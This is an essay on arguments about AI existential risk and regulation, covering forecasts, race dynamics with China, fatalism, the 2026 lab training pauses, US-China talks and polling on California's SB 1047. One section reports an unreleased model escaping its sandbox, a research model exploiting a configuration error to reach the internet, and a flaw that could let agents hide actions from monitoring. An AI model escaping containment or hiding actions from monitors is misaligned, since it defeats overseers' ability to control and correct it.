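Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack planned with the help of a chatbot.

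Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The better people knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the term for ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

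Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of his respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and they would produce some correlation on their own. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage, in some cases by Russell, and their opinions barely moved, which counts against his explanation. But a five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

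### Whether a government can use the probabilities

A sceptic could accept every date in the fast forecasts and still object to acting on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to arrive at such a number:

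- **From past cases.** A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are too different to help.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size grows. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and of how governments respond to it.
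- **From judgement.** Without cases or a theory, a forecaster has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero.

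Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many of the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

They also doubt that a track record could reveal the bias. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, under a standard scoring rule, to show that she is less accurate than a forecaster without this habit, and they conclude that nobody could detect such a bias.

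That conclusion is too strong, because the number applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, and a forecasting organisation could run a test of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reasonably reply that a forecaster might be accurate about rare events in general and wrong about AI.

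Unreliable numbers matter most when someone multiplies them by very large stakes. If a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, then with Bostrom's figure of 10^16 possible future lives, that reduction is worth ten million lives on average. Almost any policy would pass a cost-benefit test this way. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are infinite, however small the chance that God exists.

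They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a person who reasonably fears a catastrophe can also object to bearing that risk so that a company can sell a product. The principle doesn't settle whose objection should prevail.

Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the policy a government is considering. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents costs 0.02 units and removes 1% of the risk, while a halt to AI development costs 5 units and removes half of it. The table combines these made-up figures with four estimates from the tournament.

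| Estimated risk | Benefit of the reporting rule (cost 0.02) | Benefit of the halt (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (AI experts, lower quartile) | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, median) | 0.038 | 1.9 |
| 3% (AI experts, median) | 0.3 | 15 |
| 12% (AI experts, upper quartile) | 1.2 | 60 |

The reporting rule is worth its cost at all four risk estimates, while the halt is worth it only at the two highest. A government can therefore justify the reporting rule, but not the halt, without deciding which forecaster to believe. Someone who puts the risk near zero would reject both on these figures, though they might accept the reporting rule if it also helped against fraud.

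This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They say governments should act, and they favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They are less cautious when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They argue plausibly that if only a few companies build powerful models, a flaw in one affects everyone who relies on it, and fewer researchers can study the dangers. But their claim is also about unprecedented events, and it has no better statistical basis than the estimates they reject.

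### Rules that fix the wrong things

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that regulation can "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. A legislature might label all AI in insurance as high-risk, imposing the same duties on a system that refuses claims and on software that reads scanned forms. It might make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for harms that depend on how thousands of other companies use it. Or it might recognise only automated and human decisions, discouraging new ways of supervising AI that fall between the two.

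A rule requiring developers to prove that they can shut down any system they run has similar problems. It doesn't cover models that anyone can download, which the developer can't shut down because other people run them. It also requires a proof that engineers may not yet know how to give. If a legislature passed the rule too early, companies could be certified while there were still systems that nobody could shut down.

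The US government made a mistake of this kind with encryption. It restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue for a high burden of proof when a government restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

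The encryption case also shows that a government can reverse a bad rule, though not without some harm. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose regulation in general. They note that a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid, and that clear rules for small drones in 2016 led many more people to register and fly them.

The appropriate target for a rule may become clearer as the technology develops. Earlier proposals relied on the amount of computing power a company uses. In September 2026 Narayanan called fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people in the process, a more important and tractable target for regulation, though he still expected no sudden jump in what AI can do. Ball, in *Iron Makes Iron*, also supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he warns that broader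 rules on self-improvement could penalise the ordinary, long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI.

A binding rule of the kind Narayanan and Ball describe would count as early action because AI companies haven't yet closed that loop. Narayanan's example partly supports waiting, since a rule written a few years earlier might have targeted computing power instead. It also shows that waiting doesn't have to last until a disaster happens.

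### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general problem governments face in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but doesn't know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose a company rents out AI agents to run other firms' computer systems. In the first year it has a few hundred customers, and its engineers could add a reliable off switch in a month. But nobody has seen an agent fail seriously, so a regulator doesn't know whether the switch should stop one agent, every copy of it, or the programs it has written. In the third year some agents misbehave, and engineers begin to understand why. By then hospitals and banks have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.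 In the sixth year the regulator knows exactly what the switch should do, but using it would close the hospitals because they no longer have the staff to run without the agents.

People who want to wait emphasise that any rule made early on would be a guess. People who want to act early emphasise that the best rule may no longer be practical years later, when society depends on the technology. These are two sides of the same dilemma, and the choice between them depends on whether knowledge grows faster than dependence and on which mistake is harder to undo. With most products, a government can repeal a bad rule or clean up after a harm. It could not undo a catastrophe that killed everyone, but it could still repeal a bad rule, although rules can become entrenched once companies and officials have adapted to them.

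Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For AI this favours three measures:

- **Incident reporting.** Developers have to tell a regulator when a system behaves dangerously.
- **Audits.** Outside experts get access to a company's systems and records to check its safety claims.
- **Evaluation capacity.** A government employs people who can test frontier models themselves.

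These measures might have let the regulator in the example learn in the second year what it otherwise learned in the sixth. If the reports proved useless, a legislature could drop the requirement without having banned any product. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting, transparency requirements and more technical expertise in government as policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. In their 2026 essay, they describe transparency and auditing as common ground with people who expect superintelligence, and complain that the US federal government has not yet taken concrete action on them.

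These measures ease the dilemma but don't remove it. They speed up learning without slowing the growth of dependence. A regulator that learns of a danger also still needs the power to act on it, and companies have reasons to withhold the most important information. METR's study of Anthropic was voluntary, and the public couldn't see its most useful evidence. A binding audit rule could give a regulator access to that evidence even if commercial secrecy kept it from everyone else.

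### What shorter forecasts change

Of the three arguments, only remoteness depends directly on the date, and shorter forecasts defeat it. If the AI Futures Project is right, the danger could arrive before a slow legislature finished writing a law. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates leave little room for delay if a solution takes twenty years. A sceptic can still argue that AGI won't be dangerous or will never come, but those are different arguments from saying it is too early to worry.

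The argument about unreliable probabilities also applies if AGI is expected soon. A forecast of two years is as much a matter of judgement as a forecast of thirty, and people who expect AGI soon have no better method for estimating the chance of extinction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the view that superintelligence is imminent, partly because people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. The unreliability of the estimates is still a reason to oppose drastic measures that only a high estimate would justify, but it was never a strong reason to oppose cheap ones.

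The worry about premature rules is still partly justified. Faster progress makes detailed rules outdated sooner, which is a reason to write flexible rules and review them often. But faster progress also gives governments less time to wait and learn, and a government learns little while it waits if it hasn't set up reporting or hired evaluators.

Voters who give AI low priority because they think a costly ban would be premature have a reasonable case. But that case doesn't justify a government using their indifference to delay incident reporting and audits, which the leading advocates of waiting want now.

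## The view that nothing can be done

Fatalists think the outcome will be the same whenever a government acts, while people who want to wait think the government can still act later, when it knows more. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told a reporter that he could do nothing to control AI, added, "It's going to evolve," according to the Los Angeles Times.

People give at least four reasons for thinking that nothing can be done. Some think technical progress is inevitable. Others think that a country that slows down will let a rival take the lead, that researchers won't learn to control advanced AI in time, or that governments and companies can't be trusted to manage the problem. These claims support quite different conclusions, and most of them leave governments with something useful to do.

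### Inevitable progress

Mechanize, an American start-up that aims to automate all work, argues in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people have little control over which technologies they end up with, because once the groundwork exists, somebody will take the next step. History offers some support for this. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and peoples who had no contact with each other each invented farming and writing. On this view, if one company refuses to build advanced AI, another will build it slightly later. Mechanize's business depends on that conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong.

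Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's refusal rarely stops a technology, but it is much weaker evidence that a law binding every inventor would fail. The examples also include only things that people did invent, so they can't show how often people held back. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being, which many countries forbid. Human cloning is an easy case for restraint, however, because it offers little money or military power, whereas AI offers a great deal of both.

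Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, it may still be possible to change when and how it does. If a law delayed it from 2030 to 2040, researchers would have ten more years to find a dependable way to control it. The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is therefore a reason to prepare for it, and rules out only preventing it permanently.

### The race with China

President Donald Trump worries about who will build the most powerful AI. At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", he said America would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that promoters of the race present it as a choice between free American AI and a Chinese alternative. In November 2026 Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He called the dangers manageable and said he didn't mind guardrails, but opposed rules that would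 put the United States in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

Two months earlier, Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The race argument doesn't depend on that claim and is more persuasive without it. If China would build the same systems anyway, perhaps less carefully, the United States would lose its influence over the technology by slowing down, and the world would be no safer.

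An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Two rival countries each decide whether to race or slow down. A country that races alone gains 10 units, and the other loses 10. If both race or both slow down, neither gains on the other. Each country would lose 100 units from a loss of control, which can happen only if at least one of them races. The table gives the average result for one country when the danger is small (a 4% chance of losing control if one country races, 6% if both do) and when it is large (15% and 20%).

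| What the two countries do | Small danger | Large danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival slows down | +6 | −5 |
| It slows down, the rival races | −14 | −25 |
| Both race | −6 | −20 |

When the danger is small, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is large, each country does best by copying its rival. It will still race if its rival does, since −20 is better than −25, but it would slow down if it were confident that its rival was doing the same.

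In both cases, slowing down alone is a mistake, and the two countries would gain from an agreement they could check and enforce. A country that expects to win outright has less to gain, which may matter to Trump, who says America is already ahead. But the race argument, if accepted, supports a treaty. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* draws that conclusion and urges Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping to end a reckless competition by agreement.

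Some specialists also doubt the premise. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the belief that China would press on if America slowed down. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different aims. Private investment drives American AI, which leads in large models that carry out tasks, while state planning drives Chinese AI, which leads in robots and other physical systems. If so, a country that slowed down would lose less than the example assumes, though this doesn't show that China would slow down too.

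Trump also told CBS that China has no guardrails, but China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Those rules deal more with content than with loss of control.

### A technical problem that nobody solves in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work on controlling advanced AI, expressed deep pessimism about solving that problem in an April 2022 essay usually known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve it or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he argued that people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers were unsure how literally to take the essay because he published it on April Fools' Day.

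Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying out. Each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from a third to a half. Yudkowsky did not tell people to stop working, and the scale gives them a reason to keep trying when success is very unlikely. It would be a strange guide for a government with a limited budget, because it values these two improvements about equally even though the first adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and the second adds nearly 17.

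He later called for political action. In a 2023 essay for *Time* he asked for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Nate Soares argued for an international ban. He remained just as pessimistic about researchers finishing in time, so he turned to governments to give them more time.

Others have followed the same reasoning. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban it permanently. It also reports that in the week of 4 December 2026 he told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. People who are pessimistic about the technical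 problem become fatalistic only if they are equally pessimistic about politics, as Yudkowsky was in 2022.

### Distrust of companies and governments

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She didn't expect the Democrats to do better, and called everyone in Washington "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". In the same poll, about four in ten Americans said they trusted neither party on AI.

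Distrust of companies alone is a reason to pass laws. After a Senate committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren said he had shown why he "cannot be trusted" and that Congress therefore had an obligation to legislate. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 relies mainly on voluntary measures, so it offers little reassurance to people who share her distrust.

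The problem is harder when people also distrust governments, because they then don't trust the body that would enforce the law. Rules that need less trust may still be possible. A law could require developers to give outside auditors access and publish the results, so that courts, journalists and rival politicians could see whether companies and regulators were doing their jobs. Stewart hadn't given up on regulation despite her opinion of Washington, and wanted someone to protect children and privacy.

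### The form of the argument

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three kinds in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The "perversity thesis" holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what reformers intend. The "jeopardy thesis" holds that it will endanger something society has already achieved. The "futility thesis" holds that it will change nothing important. The Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca, for example, argued that giving everyone the vote would still leave a small minority in charge.

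Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to reconcile, since futility implies that society is almost impossible to change and perversity implies that it is highly sensitive to interference. People combine the two when they talk about AI. Someone may say that an American slowdown is pointless because AI will arrive anyway, and also that it would hand the future to China. Both can be true if a slowdown changes only who develops AI first. But the speaker isn't a fatalist in that case, because a government can still influence something that matters a great deal.

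*Discourses of climate delay* (William Lamb and colleagues, 2020) similarly classifies arguments for doing little about climate change made by people who accept that it is happening. One group, "surrender", contains the claims that change is impossible and that catastrophe is already unavoidable. Mechanize's essay resembles the first claim, and "Death with Dignity" resembles the second. Trump's argument about China fits in a different group, shifting responsibility to others, which includes the argument that other countries will take advantage of one that cuts its emissions.

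An argument in one of these groups can still be correct, because some reforms do fail and some disasters are unavoidable. Hirschman objected partly that people call a reform futile before it has had time to work. With AI, the step that usually needs checking is from "this remedy would fail" to "every remedy would fail". Evidence that one company can't slow the whole industry supports only the first claim.

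### Fear without a remedy

The communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one explanation of how a frightening message might produce resignation. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. A serious threat leads to action when efficacy seems high and to avoidance when it seems low.

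*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies this to drivers who text. A frightened driver who believes he can stop will put the phone away. A frightened driver who doesn't believe he can stop will reduce his fear instead, for example by telling himself that he can text safely, and will remain in as much danger as before. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the first response as protective and the second as defensive.

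The model predicts that people who hear only that AI could kill everyone will avoid the subject or deny the danger. People who also hear about a believable remedy should be more willing to act.

The general evidence for the model is mixed. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which uses the model to explain fear of AI, notes that tests of the model have produced "no clear proof". Researchers agree more widely that perceived threat and perceived ability to cope both affect persuasion. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies and found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better with advice on what to do. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. These findings support adding a remedy to a warning, but count against the fear that a warning without one will drive people away.

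Fear may also affect behaviour less directly than the model implies. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory in which fear mainly helps people learn from what they have just done. A driver who frightens himself by overtaking near a bend learns not to do it again, but voters can't learn this way from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

There is little direct evidence on AI. The TAI study developed a way to measure how threatening people find AI in different uses, but it did not test whether offering a remedy changes how people respond to a warning. Such a test would randomly assign people to a strong or weak warning, with or without a remedy, and record what they did afterwards. Coleman and colleagues found little fatalism among Americans, but they asked about extinction in general rather than about AI.

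The model also comes from research on health and safety, where people can often protect themselves without anyone's help, as a driver does by putting away a phone. A voter who wants an AI rule needs politicians to pass it, companies to obey it and perhaps a foreign rival to adopt something similar. If she thinks each of these has an even chance and is independent of the others, the chance of all three is one in eight. She could be frightened, well informed and willing to act, and still reasonably doubt that writing to her senator will achieve much.

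### When rivals have held back

Nuclear weapons are a harder test than cloning because they offered enormous military power to countries that distrusted each other. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing them in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later.

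In 1963 the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They complied, and each side could detect such tests from a distance, so neither had to rely on the other's word. The treaty also required fairly little of them, and all three kept testing underground and improving their weapons. France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

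The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning the development and stockpiling of germ weapons altogether, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest the world had seen. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

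The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union continued its own. Trump expects China to do the same with AI if the United States stops. America could accept the risk with biological weapons because it kept its nuclear weapons, but it might have no such substitute if it fell behind in AI.

These three episodes disprove the claim that rivals never hold back, though they are too few to prove why restraint lasts. They also suggest that an agreement on AI would depend heavily on what each side could observe. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the work inside them is much easier to conceal, and a better training method can spread without any new construction.

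### The letter and the pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this now.

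The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the employees' reasoning that no company or country can slow things down alone. This is the race argument, used to ask for help rather than to call for going faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the employees were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a change to the current pace. The signatures show that many insiders think coordination is worth attempting, but not that it would succeed.

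Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also held back some of its work that summer. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

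OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

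However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

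These episodes show that a leading developer can stop training, learn something useful and start again. They are weak evidence that rivals would do the same, or that anyone could stop for long. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead in an 11-day pause, but a year's pause would be four times as long as the lead itself. Each pause also followed an incident, so none shows that a company would stop because of a forecast. OpenAI was repairing its containment, which is a much smaller task than the one Yudkowsky thinks researchers won't finish.

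Governments can hold back AI too. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. The government did this while it was determined to win a race with China, so competition hadn't made restraint impossible. But it was restricting access to finished models, and a developer can keep training a model it isn't allowed to sell.

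### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to discuss AI accidents in the autumn of 2026, though they avoided some of the hardest subjects. In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for dangerous AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks. Days later the governments agreed to a regular dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

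Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the leaders' November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither these aims nor this agreement commits either country to slow AI development.

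The rivalry continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the summit, and that China threatened countermeasures. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, and would not allow it. He was rejecting the kind of agreement that would make it safer for both countries to slow down. When a government rejects such an agreement, the lack of one is partly its own choice, and is therefore poor evidence that agreement is impossible.

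Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He adds that talking could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

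Even the modest goal of an incident channel requires domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. As of 4 December 2026, mandatory incident reporting was still one of several proposals before the US Congress.

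## The view that the public is worried and politicians are the obstacle

A poll in July 2023 found that most American voters wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. Some campaigners think voters have little to do with Congress's delay since then. They argue that the public already wants binding rules, but that officials give way to lobbying by the companies those rules would bind. In their view, talk of public apathy gives those officials an excuse.

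The 2023 poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that has supplied much of the evidence for this view. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 82% of the voters surveyed didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. AIPI is not neutral. Its 2024 press release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* says that AIPI wants to shape public opinion as well as measure it, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The release also concedes that AI is less salient than other issues.

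Other groups use polls to embarrass particular legislators. In May 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, surveyed 866 likely voters in Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's California district. A majority opposed his efforts to weaken the state's protections against catastrophic AI risk. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) makes the same charge against Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

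These groups have an interest in finding support for regulation, but researchers without a bill to promote have found it too. Carnegie California (2025), part of a foreign policy research organisation, surveyed 1,601 Californians in summer 2025. Respondents thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm.

### California's SB 1047

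California came close to passing such a law in 2024, and campaigners cite its failure more than any other case. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any model then known.

Those developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held the developers liable if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* adds that the bill would have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and created a board to oversee the rules.

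The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn off their models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that this applied only to models they directly controlled, so it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded.

California's SB 1047 would have been early action, and legislators knew that it concerned long-term AI risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for members, *SB 1047* (2024), began by quoting current and former employees of AI companies who warned that people could lose control of autonomous systems, possibly leading to human extinction. The bill passed 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on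 29 September 2024.

### What the polls on the bill found

The title of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) shows how the bill's supporters saw the decision. The group formally backed the bill as a co-sponsor. Public support was overwhelming in some polls but not in others.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor, commissioned the earliest of these polls. For its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research told 800 likely voters that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, help create biological weapons. The description mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% were in favour. In September, Economic Security Project Action, a sister organisation of Economic Security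 California Action, had YouGov put nearly the same description to 1,136 registered voters across the country. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% support.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that found the opposite. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told likely voters that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years (the state has about 18 million jobs). He then described a bill that might drive employers away and under which "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Only 28% supported it. The bill before the legislature applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could fund, so respondents were judging a rather different bill.

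AIPI gave respondents arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July poll of 1,000 Californians, found 59% in favour of the bill. After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote another in September with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI and then worked at a research centre at George Mason University. That poll found 62% in favour among 1,018 likely voters.

| Poll (2024) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
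|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | none against the bill | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, July | both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | only against the bill | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | none against the bill | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | both sides | 62% | 25% |

A swing of 50 points between descriptions of the same bill suggests that many respondents formed a view as they read the question. The polls that presented both sides are the most informative, and they show a clear majority for the bill. AIPI's *Poll* from August also found a majority, with 65% in favour and 25% against.

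That majority weakened as respondents learned more about the dispute. In the poll Ball helped write, 62% supported the bill after a short account of the arguments, giving supporters a 37-point lead. When the pollsters presented a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%, a 15-point lead. The three questions weren't identical, so the fall doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

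The best-known figure, that 80% of voters wanted Newsom to sign, partly reflects how the question was asked. In the YouGov poll, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% weren't sure. When the next question asked what Newsom should do, 80% said he should sign the bill and 20% said he should reject it. The published results show no "not sure" option for that question. If nobody else switched sides, most of the undecided chose rejection. AIPI's July poll included a "not sure" option, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure.

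### Who lobbied

The bill's opponents had money and good access to the governor. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The American Prospect reports that the firm also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, hired its first lobbyist in California, who also had close ties to Newsom. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "premature" in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

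Some elected Democrats joined them. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom in August to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, publicly opposed it the next day. Three of the eight represented parts of Silicon Valley. Over their careers they had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and those firms' employees. This doesn't show that the money changed their minds, because companies and their staff also give to politicians who already agree with them or who represent the area where they work.

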